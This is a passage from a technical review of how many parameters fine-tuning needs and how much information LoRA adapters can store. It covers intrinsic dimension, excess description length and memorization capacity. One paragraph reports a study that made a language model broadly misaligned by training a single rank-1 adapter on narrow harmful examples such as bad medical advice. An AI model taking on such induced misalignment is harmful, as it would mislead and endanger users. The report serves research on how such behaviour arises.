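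For a network with 199,210 weights that recognizes handwritten digits, the intrinsic dimension was about 750, or 0.4 percent of the weights. Li and colleagues then varied the size of the network by a factor of 24, and the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, so almost all the extra weights in the larger networks were redundant for this task. Ordinary small networks generally needed more than 750 weights to score as well, so the intrinsic dimension was not low just because the target score was low.

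The number of dimensions needed depends on how well the network suits the data. A convolutional network, which is built to find local patterns in images, needed 290 dimensions for the same digits. When Li and colleagues scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, which destroys local patterns, the convolutional network needed 1,400, while the ordinary network still needed 750. Balancing a simulated pendulum took 4 dimensions and playing the video game Pong took 6,000. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Li and colleagues could show only that a network with 1.2 million weights needed more than 500,000.

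They also gave 50,000 digit images random labels, so that the network could only memorize them. The network needed 190,000 trained parameters to do this, or 3.8 per label, whereas it had needed only 750 in total for the correct labels.

### Pretrained language models

An ordinary random table would be impractically large for a language model. For RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million weights, a table with 1,000 columns would take up 1.42 terabytes. Aghajanyan and colleagues instead used the Fastfood transform, which replaces the table with a fixed series of simple, fast operations, such as random sign flips and reorderings. They tried 100 values of d between 10 and 10,000, each with four learning rates. The d trained numbers also determined the final layer, which turns the model's output into a label.

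Aghajanyan and colleagues used two main tasks. In MRPC, which has about 3,700 training pairs, the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases. BERT-base, with 110 million weights, reached the 90 percent mark on MRPC with 1,861 dimensions. In QQP, which has about 363,000 training pairs, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The researchers also tried a version in which some of the trained numbers scaled the update in each layer.

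| Model | Weights (millions) | MRPC | MRPC with layer strengths | QQP | QQP with layer strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

To see what pretraining contributes, they pretrained a RoBERTa-base model from scratch and measured the dimension of six tasks after every 10,000 steps. The dimension fell steadily on all six, although the model never saw the tasks' training data during pretraining. Harder tasks needed more dimensions throughout. In a separate comparison of existing models, including BART, T5 and XLNet, larger models tended to need fewer dimensions on MRPC. These models also differed in their pretraining data and methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. BERT-large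 is an exception to the trend in the table, where it needed more dimensions than BERT-base on MRPC without layer strengths.

Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret pretraining as compression, in which a model that has learned more about language in general needs a shorter description of any particular task. At 32 bits each, the 207 trained parameters for RoBERTa-large take up 828 bytes.

### What 90 percent of a score measures

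A model can earn much of its MRPC score without learning anything about paraphrases. Of the 408 sentence pairs in the benchmark's development set, 279 are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "paraphrase" scores 68.4 percent. Aghajanyan and colleagues give the example of a fully fine-tuned model that scores 85 percent, which sets the mark at 0.9 × 85 = 76.5 percent. Full fine-tuning gains 16.6 points over the constant answer, and a model needs 8.1 of those points, just under half, to reach the mark. A mark that required 90 percent of the gain would be 83.3 percent.

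The problem is worse with weaker models. If full fine-tuning reaches only 75 percent, the mark is 67.5 percent, which the constant answer already beats, so a weak model can appear to need very few dimensions. This error would lower the counts for the early, weak versions of RoBERTa, yet Aghajanyan and colleagues report that those versions needed the most dimensions. The decline during pretraining is therefore probably real, even if the individual counts are too low to describe learning the task.

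In digit recognition, guessing among the ten digits scores about 10 percent. If full training scores 98 percent, 90 percent of that score is 88.2 percent, and reaching it requires 89 percent of the gain over guessing. A network at that threshold still makes almost six times as many errors as a fully trained one (11.8 percent instead of 2 percent). Li and colleagues found that matching the full score could take nearly as many dimensions as the network has weights. They chose the 90 percent threshold partly because the number of dimensions needed to match the full score changed greatly with tiny, random differences in accuracy.

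A random subspace gives only an upper bound on how many parameters a task needs, because better-chosen directions may do the same with fewer. Just adding the layer strengths cut BERT-large's dimension on MRPC from 2,493 to 1,037. The number of dimensions also overstates how much information must be learned. The 50,000 random digit labels contain at most about 166,000 bits, which would fit in 5,200 numbers of 32 bits if training could use every bit, but random subspace training needed 190,000 numbers.

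Kim and colleagues found that full fine-tuning can change the weights of RoBERTa-base by a matrix of almost full rank, so a small intrinsic dimension does not mean that full fine-tuning changes the weights in only a few directions.

Aghajanyan and colleagues use the intrinsic dimension, d, to explain why large models do well on new examples after training on small datasets. They prove that the gap between the error on the training data and the error on new data is at most of order √(d/n) for n examples, however many weights the model has. Under the bit-counting formula from the previous section, the gap is at most about 15 percentage points for RoBERTa-large's 774 parameters on QQP, at 32 bits each. For the 207 parameters on MRPC, the limit is about 79 points, which guarantees almost nothing. MRPC's limit is looser because it has only about a hundredth of the data, which outweighs the smaller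 number of parameters.

### Elicitation with tens of parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports how much of the performance gap between a pretrained and a fully fine-tuned model can be recovered by training a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Measuring from the pretrained model's score avoids counting what the model could already do. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent. Logistic (S-shaped) curves fitted the results across different tasks, model families and sizes, including reasoning models.

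Recovery rises gradually with the number of trained parameters, so a task has no single natural dimension. Tens of parameters may be enough to recover half the gap, while recovering 95 percent may take a thousand times as many. These counts are upper bounds because the parameters were chosen at random, and fewer might be enough if they were chosen well.

Much of the gap between the pretrained and fully fine-tuned scores may come from the answer format. Suppose a pretrained model scores 5 percent on a four-choice test because it writes a paragraph instead of a letter, and full fine-tuning raises this to 65 percent. Recovering half the gap brings the score to 35 percent, but the model could get 25 percent by naming letters at random. In that case, training a few parameters would have taught the model mainly to answer with a letter, and most of the improvement in choosing the right letter would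 still be missing.

Learning the format is a less likely explanation when a task needs long chains of reasoning. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 29 examples of reasoning written by DeepSeek R1, another model. The version with 32 billion weights recovered substantial reasoning performance, and it also made large gains when trained with a rank-1 LoRA that had 0.03 percent as many trainable parameters. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights improved only slightly or got worse, although their loss on held-out examples fell. They apparently learned to predict the style of the reasoning without getting better at solving the problems. This fits the earlier finding that larger pretrained models need smaller updates.

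Turner and colleagues (2025) made a language model broadly misaligned by training a single rank-1 adapter on harmful examples from a narrow domain, such as bad medical advice. Even a broad change in behaviour can therefore require few trained parameters, presumably because the pretrained model could already produce the behaviour.

### Excess description length

Counting trained parameters doesn't directly show whether training elicited an ability or taught one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose counting bits of information instead. If a model gives the correct answer probability p, its loss on that answer is log₂(1/p) bits. Sending the answer to someone who has the same model takes about the same number of bits, since a good code uses short messages for likely answers.

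Suppose Alice has a set of training questions with answers, while Bob has only the questions. Both have the same pretrained model. Alice uses the model to encode the first answer and sends it to Bob, and both then train their models on it in the same way. She encodes the second answer with the updated model, and so on. As the model improves, the answers take fewer bits. The total number of bits is the sum of the losses on each example just before the model trains on it. Further passes over the data add nothing to the total, because Bob already has all the answers.

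The excess description length (EDL) for n examples is

EDL = total bits sent − n × (the final model's average loss on new examples)

The subtracted part is the amount of information still needed to encode n new answers with the trained model. The difference is the information in the training data that the model has turned into better predictions.

A model that guesses on four-choice questions has a loss of 2 bits per question. Suppose one model trains on 1,000 such questions, and its loss stays at 2 bits for the first five, then drops to 0.2 and stays there on both later training questions and new ones. Its EDL is 5 × (2 − 0.2) = 9 bits. If a second model's loss instead falls evenly from 2 to 0.2 over all 1,000 questions, the average excess is 0.9 bits and the EDL is about 900 bits. Both models start and finish with the same loss, but the first needed about a hundredth of the information.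 Donoway and colleagues would take the first pattern as a sign of elicitation and the second as a sign of teaching.

EDL counts only information that helps with new examples. If the labels are random, a model can memorize all of them without improving its predictions on new data, so the expected EDL is zero. EDL therefore differs from storage capacity, which includes memorized facts.

In elicitation, a few examples may be enough to indicate which of the model's existing abilities it should use. If 1,024 rules are equally likely and each gives a different answer to some question, one answer identifies the rule and supplies 10 bits. A yes-or-no label contains at most one bit on average, so it can't supply more than that about the rule on average. Donoway and colleagues argue that such a label can supply many bits, but this happens only when the particular label is very surprising.

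In teaching, the EDL per example can rise as the dataset grows, because a new ability may combine several concepts, and each one learned makes the others more useful. This rise can last until every concept has appeared at least once, which takes about 29 random examples on average for a task with ten equally common concepts. In elicitation, the EDL per example falls from the start, because later examples repeat what the first few established. Learning the answer format can disturb this pattern, so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting the loss only on the answer itself.

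*Bits That Count* (2026) reports experiments with Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models, on tasks such as arithmetic and reasoning, that show the expected patterns for teaching and elicitation. It reports that a single example with a few bits of information can often elicit a large fraction of a model's best performance, and that teaching to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information. The researchers also taught some models a skill, such as multiplication, before measuring a task that used it. The task then changed from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of different tasks, because the researchers controlled whether the model already had the skill.

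The EDL depends on how a model is trained as well as on what it could do beforehand. With a very small learning rate, a model improves slowly even if it already has the ability, so the early losses stay high and the EDL grows. Slow training can therefore be mistaken for the model learning a new ability. Donoway and colleagues accept this dependence and recommend keeping the training method fixed when comparing models or tasks. A fixed learning rate may still suit one model better than another, so a fair comparison also needs well-tuned settings.

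EDL is also meant to predict when an adapter is too small. According to Donoway and colleagues, adapters do clearly worse than full fine-tuning when the EDL exceeds roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter in elicitation, but only above about 1 bit in teaching. For an adapter with 10,000 parameters, those thresholds are roughly 100 to 1,000 bits in elicitation and about 10,000 in teaching. *Bits That Count* finds that such thresholds reliably predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning.

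A storage limit alone can't explain both thresholds, since parameters that can each store a whole bit during teaching should not be full at a hundredth of a bit during elicitation. A very small adapter may fail at elicitation because it has too few directions to steer the model precisely enough, even though it still has storage capacity. Donoway and colleagues leave the cause open. Their analysis covers supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't directly apply to reinforcement learning, where training only 13 parameters has improved a model.

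### LoRA on random networks

Intrinsic dimension falls during pretraining, but many of the networks of Li and colleagues needed few dimensions even though they started from random weights. In *A Little Rank Goes a Long Way*, Hazan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use LoRA to test whether small updates work only because of pretraining. They fill a network's weight matrices with random numbers, freeze them, and train low-rank adapters, together with a scaling factor for each layer and usually the output layer. On nine benchmarks, they report 96 to 100 percent of the performance of full training while training 0.5 to 40 percent of the parameters.

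These ranges combine quite different results. The table gives accuracy, except for predicting deaths in intensive care, where the score is the chance that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived.

| Task | Starting network | Rank | Share trained | LoRA | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Random | 8 | 3.7% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| Deaths in intensive care | Random | 1 | 3.7% | 0.832 | 0.836 |
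| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Random | 16 | 38.3% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Topics of research papers | Random | 32 | 35.6% | 70.1% | 71.9% |
| Film reviews | Pretrained | 8 | 0.5% | 85.1% | 85.7% |
| Flower species | Pretrained | 1 | 1.2% | 94.5% | 96.8% |
| Flower species | Random | 16 | 4.0% | 54.3% | 96.8% |

The 0.5 percent in the headline comes from the film review test, which used a pretrained network. Accuracy at recognizing flower species dropped to 54.3 percent with a random network. The 96.8 percent in that row comes from a pretrained, fully fine-tuned network, so the difference reflects the value of pretraining more than the loss from low rank.

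Some of the other tasks need very little from the random network. Hazan and colleagues replaced all the random weights with zeros, and rank-8 adapters still scored 96.3 percent on the digits. With those weights at zero, LoRA trains a small low-rank network from scratch. For predicting deaths in intensive care, the rank-1 version trains 3,482 parameters. A fully trained ordinary network with only 2,210 weights scored almost the same, at 0.831, so the task is easy enough for a small model of either kind.

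Hazan and colleagues argue that the random weights matter, since accuracy drops when they change during training. At rank 2, redrawing the weights several times within each batch of digits cut accuracy from 92.6 to 41.5 percent. But replacing the random weights with zeros works about as well on this task as keeping them fixed, so the drop may only show that constantly changing weights add noise that a small adapter can't remove.

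Language modelling is a harder test. With a random network of about 1.2 billion weights, rank-8 adapters reached a loss of 3.95 (a perplexity of about 52) on a collection of Wikipedia articles, compared with 3.16 (about 23) for full training. The gap in loss was 0.63 in the smallest model, 0.94 at 300 million weights and 0.79 at the largest size.

The adapters had 3.6 million parameters, or 0.3 percent of the weights inside the network. This count excludes the 53 million weights in the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers, which Hazan and colleagues also trained. They compare the result with a fully trained model of 2.4 million weights, which had a loss of 5.01, and conclude that a large random network makes each trained parameter more useful. Counting all trained weights leads to the opposite conclusion, because a fully trained model with 30 million weights reached a loss of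 3.76, lower than that of the random network, which had almost twice as many trained weights.

Small updates can therefore work on simple tasks without pretraining, so LoRA's success on such a task is not by itself evidence that it draws on pretrained knowledge. On harder tasks, adapters on random networks either train a large share of the parameters or perform much worse than a pretrained model, so the results don't show that pretraining is unimportant there. Hazan and colleagues propose measuring a task's complexity by the lowest sufficient rank, but this rank also depends on the network. When they shrank the intensive-care network to its smallest size, the rank needed for the same task rose from 1 to 4.

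### Predicting the dimension

Finding an intrinsic dimension normally takes many training runs. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a formula that estimates it from the shape of the loss. Larsen and colleagues had earlier used the curvature of the loss and the distance from the starting weights to a solution, and Cheng and colleagues add the direction of the solution.

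The number of trained parameters a task needs depends partly on the direction from the starting weights to the solution, because most changes to a network's weights barely affect its loss, while a few affect it strongly. Suppose the loss is half the sum, over all directions, of the curvature times the squared distance from the solution. Ten directions have a curvature of 100, and thousands of others have a curvature of 0.001. If the solution is at distance 1 along one of the flat directions, the starting loss is only 0.0005, so there is almost nothing to learn. If it is at distance 1 along a steep direction, the starting loss is 50, and a random subspace needs about ten dimensions or somewhat more, because it has to correct the error in that direction without creating errors in the other nine steep ones. A formula that uses only curvature and distance gives the same answer in both cases.

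In controlled tests, including some with curvatures taken from neural networks, the new formula closely matched the dimension at which random subspaces began to contain good solutions. When direction mattered, it was much more accurate than formulas that ignore direction. The transition is sharp for a fixed target loss, but the share of the gap recovered in the elicitation experiments rises gradually. Both can be true because each higher score can have its own threshold dimension.

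To use the full formula, a developer must estimate where the solution lies before training in the subspace, for example from a trial run. If only the distance to the solution is known, Cheng and colleagues use a more cautious estimate. If neither the location nor the distance is known reliably, they start with a small subspace and enlarge it during training. The theory describes a loss that is roughly quadratic around the solution. It predicts whether a good solution exists in the subspace, not whether training will find it. In full training runs on image and language models, the transition was again sharp, but where it occurred depended on the training procedure.

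## How many bits an adapter can store

Researchers measure an adapter's storage capacity by keeping the adapter fixed and adding training data until it can't memorize any more, whereas they find an intrinsic dimension by training fewer and fewer parameters on the same task until the score drops. The bit-counting bound on capacity is 16 or 32 bits per trained parameter, depending on the number format. In the longest training runs so far, LoRA has stored 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with about 4 for full fine-tuning.

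### Measuring storage with random tokens

A model that predicts a sentence well may have memorized it or may have learned the language. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2026), in *How much can language models memorize?*, avoid this ambiguity by training models on random tokens, which leave nothing to learn except the sequences. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, apply the same method to adapters. Each of their sequences has 64 tokens, each drawn with equal probability from 2,048 options. Identifying one of 2,048 tokens takes 11 bits, so a sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no code can store such sequences in fewer bits on average.

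As with the excess description length, encoding a token with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. The information stored about a sequence is then

max(0, 704 − the bits the model needs to encode it)

If the trained model gives every correct token a probability of one half, encoding the sequence takes 64 bits, and the model has stored the other 640. If it still gives each token a probability of 1/2,048, it has stored nothing. Tan and colleagues add up the stored bits over the whole training set and repeat the experiment with larger sets. They take the largest total as the capacity and divide it by the number of trained parameters. As a check, they also scored 1,024 unseen random sequences, and the measure stayed below 0.25 bits per sequence.

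Morris and colleagues found that GPT-style models trained from scratch can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The figure depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed their method with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Its models were tiny, and the smallest stored at most about 4,900 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information language models can store. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies, drawing each person's details at random so they knew how much information a biography contained. With 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 fields of study and 263 employers, each person's details contain about 47 bits, plus a few for the name. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only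 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each did not reduce the capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Other training data can reduce how many facts a model stores. When seven eighths of the training tokens were useless, the capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. With a special token in front of the useful text, the capacity of a model of the same size fell by only a factor of 2.

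### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues pretrained a model with 2.2 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and then trained adapters on it to memorize random sequences. The model's small size made runs of 256,000 steps practical. Some adapters changed only the attention layers and others only the MLP layers, which process each token separately. The totals below are the number of parameters times the bits per parameter.

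| What they trained | Parameters | Bits per parameter, 16,000 steps | Bits per parameter, 256,000 steps | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 | 8.8 million |
| LoRA on both, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 | 670,000 |
| LoRA on MLP only, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 | 118,000 |
| LoRA on both, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.99 | 110,000 |
| LoRA on attention only, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 | 75,000 |
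| LoRA on both, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 | 29,000 |
| 190 prompt vectors | 36,000 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 7,000 |

The rank-16 adapter has 9 percent as many parameters as the full model and stored almost 8 percent as many bits. At that rank, an adapter therefore stores less than the full model mainly because it has fewer parameters, not because its low-rank form wastes them. Training on more sequences increased the amount stored only slightly. After 128,000 steps, the same adapter had stored about 620,000 bits from either 2,048 or 4,096 sequences, and 653,000 bits from 8,192 sequences, which contain 5.8 million bits in total.

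Storage grows slightly faster than rank, roughly as r^1.13. Going from rank 1 to rank 16 multiplies the parameters by 16 and the stored bits by about 23. The redundancy in LoRA's two factors can't explain this, because it takes up a larger share of the parameters at higher ranks. Training speed explains part of the faster growth. The rank-16 adapter stored 71 percent more bits per parameter than the rank-1 adapter after 16,000 steps, but only 42 percent more after 256,000.

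How much an adapter stores also depends on where it acts. With about the same number of parameters, the MLP adapter stored 51 percent more than the attention adapter. Tan and colleagues suggest that an MLP adapter changes the model's internal state at a position directly, while an attention adapter changes it only through averages over earlier positions. This gap also narrowed with training, from 93 percent after 16,000 steps to the final 51 percent, so some of it may reflect slower learning rather than a lower limit.

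In a single run with 64 random sequences, the data contained only 1.2 bits of information per trained parameter, but the 190 prompt vectors stored less than a sixth of it, about as much as ten sequences contain. A prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so most of the information its numbers could hold never reaches the predictions in a usable form.

### Pretrained models and random ones

Tan and colleagues could train larger models only for shorter runs. A rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B has about 550,000 trainable parameters. After 16,000 steps, it had stored 98 percent of the information in 800 sequences, 93 percent in 1,600 and 54 percent in 3,200. That 54 percent is about 1.2 million bits, or 2.22 bits per trainable parameter. Training on the same data for 64,000 steps raised the figure to 2.53. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the adapter reached 2.00 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps.

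Placement made a bigger difference here. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, an MLP adapter stored 2.27 bits per parameter, while an attention adapter of similar size stored only 0.53. At three times the learning rate, the MLP adapter stored 2.29 and the attention adapter stored nothing. The attention adapter had stored more at the lower rate, so at least its result at the higher rate reflects a failure of training rather than its capacity.

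A pretrained model predicts random data worse than uniform guessing would, because it was trained on ordinary text. Before adapter training, Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 1,068 bits to encode a 704-bit random sequence, and Pythia-70M, an older and smaller model, needed 1,958. An adapter has to remove this excess before any bits count as stored. This probably contributed to the low measurements for three Pythia models, which were between 0.73 and 1.32 bits per parameter.

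Tan and colleagues tested whether pretraining lets an adapter store more by attaching the same rank-16 adapter to a pretrained model and to one with random weights. The adapter stored 2.80 bits per parameter on the pretrained model but only 0.71 on the random one. The difference came from the scale of the output scores, which softmax converts to probabilities. In the random model, the highest possible score was about 3.8, while the other 2,047 tokens had scores near zero. Since e^3.8 is about 45, the correct token could get a probability of at most 45/(45 + 2,047), or about 2 percent. Even an adapter that always gave the correct token the highest possible score would therefore have stored only about half of the 11 bits per token.

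Tan and colleagues added one trainable number that multiplies all the scores. With this addition, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random model and 2.96 on the pretrained model. Most other adapters also stored slightly more on the random model. Pretraining therefore doesn't increase how much arbitrary data an adapter can store. This is consistent with Hazan and colleagues successfully training adapters on random networks, but the conclusion doesn't cover tasks that a pretrained model partly knows.

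### Why the readings are lower bounds

Each of these figures is a lower bound on capacity, because it is an amount that an adapter did store. Readings on the small model were still rising by 2 to 7 percent with each doubling of training time, and a better training algorithm might store more in the same parameters. The measure also ignores sequences learned only in part. On 6,400 sequences, the adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B scored zero because none of them took fewer than 704 bits to encode, even though the adapter had reduced the bits needed to encode an unseen random sequence from 1,068 to about 840. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest dataset gave the highest total, so a larger one might have given more.

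Even the lower bounds are large in absolute terms. For example, a model with 7 billion parameters might have 32 layers, each with four attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 and three MLP matrices of 4,096 by 11,008. A rank-16 adapter on all of these matrices would train 4 × 16 × 8,192 numbers for attention and 3 × 16 × 15,104 for the MLP in each layer, or about 1.25 million per layer and 40 million in total. At 2 bits per number, it could store 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes of incompressible data. That is enough for about 2.4 million random ten-digit telephone numbers. At the same rate, a rank-8 adapter on a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix could store only about 4,000 telephone numbers.

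Ten megabytes is also enough to raise privacy concerns, because people often publish adapters trained on data they would not publish. Tan and colleagues therefore inserted secrets into ordinary training data to test whether adapters stored them.

### Telephone numbers and facts

*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested storage on more practical material. The study trained adapters on telephone numbers of invented people and on false statements that contradict what the model learned in pretraining, such as that Paris is in Italy. It used two 8-billion-parameter models, ranks from 2 to 1,024, and between 1,000 and 20,000 tokens of data. At a fixed rank, accuracy fell as the amount of data grew, and it fell sooner at low ranks.

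They also measured efficiency by dividing the most data an adapter could hold at a set accuracy by its number of parameters. Efficiency was highest at low ranks, whereas Tan and colleagues found that higher ranks stored more per parameter. The size of the tests may explain the disagreement. Once an adapter can hold all 20,000 tokens, raising its rank further lowers the measured efficiency, even if the adapter could have held far more.

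On a longer telephone book of 64,000 tokens, a single large adapter did poorly. Several small adapters with the same total number of parameters, each trained on part of the book, stayed accurate as long as the researchers switched on the right one for each question. Choosing the adapter supplies some information, but only 3 bits per question with eight adapters, for example, compared with the 33 bits in a ten-digit number. So the large adapter probably had enough parameters, but training failed to use them well. In a separate test on research papers, the researchers used a standard text-similarity search to choose the adapter. The search made enough mistakes that the small adapters could do worse than one adapter trained on all the papers.

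The form of the training data also affected what an adapter retained. A language model graded Llama-3.1-8B's answers to questions about the papers. The average grade was 3.2 when the adapter trained on the original text, 5.9 when it trained on questions and answers written from the text, and 6.8 when it trained on a combination of several formats.

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, propose a formula for how rank and length affect memorization. When an adapter of rank r trains on ℓ tokens, the average loss per token falls by about

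C × r^α × ℓ^(−β) + b

where the constants depend on the model and the data. The formula accounted for at least 98 percent of the variation in their experiments on two 8-billion-parameter models, with both telephone numbers and long passages. It held whether the passages were ordinary text, random tokens or a mixture. If β were 1 and b were 0, the total reduction over all the tokens would be the same at every length, as one would expect of a store that is already full. Xu and colleagues left out runs in which the average loss had fallen below 0.69, so the formula describes adapters that have not yet memorized most of their data.

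A low average loss does not guarantee that the model can recite a text. A model that always outputs its most likely token is certain to output the correct one only when that token has a probability above one half. Below that, another token may be more likely, and a single mistake can cause errors in the rest of the text. Suppose a model gives each correct digit of a telephone number a probability of 0.4. It needs 13 bits to encode the ten digits instead of 33, so it has stored 20 bits, but it may still get every digit wrong.

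An adapter can fail at exact recall long before it runs out of bits. Xu and colleagues trained adapters on one MLP layer of Qwen3-8B to memorize between about 100 and 3,200 telephone numbers. A rank-1 adapter has about 49,000 parameters and, at 2 bits per parameter, could hold roughly 3,000 ten-digit numbers, but on average it recited only 2.3 percent of the numbers correctly. Recall rose to 37.5 percent at rank 4 and 99.5 percent at rank 32.

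Xu and colleagues raised recall without adding any parameters by concentrating training on the tokens whose probability was still below one half, particularly those around the first mistake. For Llama-3.1-8B at rank 64, average recall of the telephone numbers rose from 59.3 to 100 percent, so ordinary training had evidently left much of that adapter's capacity unused.

### New facts at the expense of old ones

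Developers usually want to add facts without harming the rest of the model, and this requirement may be a tighter limit than the adapter's storage capacity. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained rank-1 adapters on the MLP layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to teach it up to 3,000 facts it did not know. The adapters learned all the facts in a set of 500 and 98 percent of those in a set of 3,000. But the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 67.7 percent to 64.9 percent with 500 new facts and to 57.9 percent with 3,000. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong, accuracy fell from 38.2 to 29.4 percent with 3,000 facts.

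The adapters were probably far from full. Each has about 1.8 million parameters and could hold about 3.5 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. Even if every fact took 50 bits, 3,000 facts would need only 150,000 bits.

The pattern of damage also suggests a cause other than limited storage. Learning just 10 facts lowered MMLU accuracy to 61.5 percent, which was worse than learning 500. Training on ten paraphrases of each of the 3,000 questions added no new facts but lowered accuracy to 44.1 percent. Most of the fine-tuned versions also almost never declined to answer the researchers' questions, while the original model declined 15 percent of them. After learning 10 facts, one version answered with the name of the French town Alençon 9,393 times.

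Mixing in one fact that the model had already learned for each of the 3,000 new ones reduced the damage to MMLU accuracy, which was 62.3 percent instead of 57.9, though the adapter learned only 92 percent of the new facts. With ten such facts for each new one, the adapter learned only 48 percent of the new facts, and MMLU accuracy was 55.4 percent, lower than with none mixed in. All these adapters were trained for ten passes over their data at the same fairly high learning rate, so fewer passes or a lower rate might have done less harm.

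### A theory of memorized sequences

In *Statistical mechanics of episodic memory in LLMs*, Stepanyants, Pan and colleagues (2026) calculate the maximum length of text a LoRA adapter can memorize. They adapt only the last matrix in the model's final MLP layer. They count a text as memorized if the correct next token gets the highest score at every position.

LoRA's matrix A reduces the context at each position to a vector x of R numbers, where R is the rank. The matrix B determines a vector h of the same length for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the pretrained model's score for that token plus the dot product h · x.

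The theory is simplest at rank 2 and without the pretrained scores. Each token is then an arrow from the centre of a circle, and each context is a direction. The model predicts the token whose arrow reaches furthest in the context's direction. When it must predict many different tokens in a long text, their arrows crowd together around the circle. A token whose arrow stopped short of the edge would score lower than its neighbours, so every token in the text needs an arrow that reaches the edge and points almost exactly in the direction of its context.

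Counting equations then gives an upper limit on the length of the text. Suppose the text contains P different tokens and the adapted matrix has N outputs, so B contains NR trained numbers. If the directions of the contexts are fixed in advance, all R numbers in each token's arrow must match a given direction. This gives PR equations with NR unknowns, so P can be at most N. If training can also choose the directions, only the length of each arrow matters, which gives one equation per token and raises the limit to P = NR. For N = 4,096 and rank 2, an adapter could memorize at most 4,096 tokens with fixed directions and 8,192 with trained ones.

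These limits apply when the vocabulary contains only the tokens in the text. Every other token adds a further condition, because its arrow must stay inside the circle. Stepanyants and colleagues work out the effect with the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials. For a vocabulary of M tokens, with M much larger than N, they find

P ≈ NR / (2 ln(M/N))

The length of text an adapter can store therefore grows in proportion to rank times width and falls only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size M. If M grows from 100 times N to 10,000 times N, the length halves. The amount of information falls much less, because specifying each token takes log₂ M bits, which increases with M.

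The formula is only approximate at realistic sizes. For 600-token stories with about 290 distinct tokens and a vocabulary of 128,256, the full theory requires a width of about 750 at rank 2. At that width, the short formula gives only about half as many distinct tokens. At 17 bits each, 290 distinct tokens carry about 4,900 bits. The smallest adapter that could store them has 2 × (750 + 290) = 2,080 parameters, or about 2.4 bits per parameter. This is within the range Tan and colleagues measured, though the match may be partly luck, since the theory covers a single matrix of ideal size.

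Restoring the pretrained scores of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced the width needed to store the stories from 750 to between 120 and 200. The pretrained model already predicts many of the tokens in an ordinary story, and when it is wrong it usually ranks the correct token near the top, so the adapter has to raise the correct token above only a few competitors at each position. The pretrained model cannot predict random tokens this way, which is why Tan and colleagues found no benefit from pretraining.

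Pretraining also makes recall more reliable. Without the pretrained scores, the margin by which the correct token wins shrinks as 1/P² at rank 2. For the stories, the margin was about 0.0002 without those scores and 0.22 with them. A larger margin matters when the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, instead of always taking the most likely one. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. The temperature at which the model had an even chance of reciting a whole story without error was 0.02 to 0.04 with the pretrained scores, about a hundred times higher than without them. At 0.5, the model with the pretrained scores departed from the text of one story after the first word.

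The theory covers storage of a single text and does not constrain the model's behavior on other text. Once the adapted model's output deviated from a memorized story, it became incoherent.

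## Low-rank and full fine-tuning compared on the same supervised data

The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning depends largely on how much the model has to learn. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that LoRA does worse. A year later, Thinking Machines found no gap on ordinary instruction data when the rank was high enough. The two studies' findings are closer than their titles suggest, and some of the remaining difference comes from training settings.

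### Code and mathematics

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, using both continued pretraining and instruction tuning for each. In continued pretraining, the model trained on Python code or mathematical web pages for up to 20 billion tokens. In instruction tuning, it trained on questions with answers, making up to 16 passes through 73 million tokens of programming data or 103 million tokens of mathematics data. The adapters covered all the attention and MLP matrices, at rank 16, 64 or 256.

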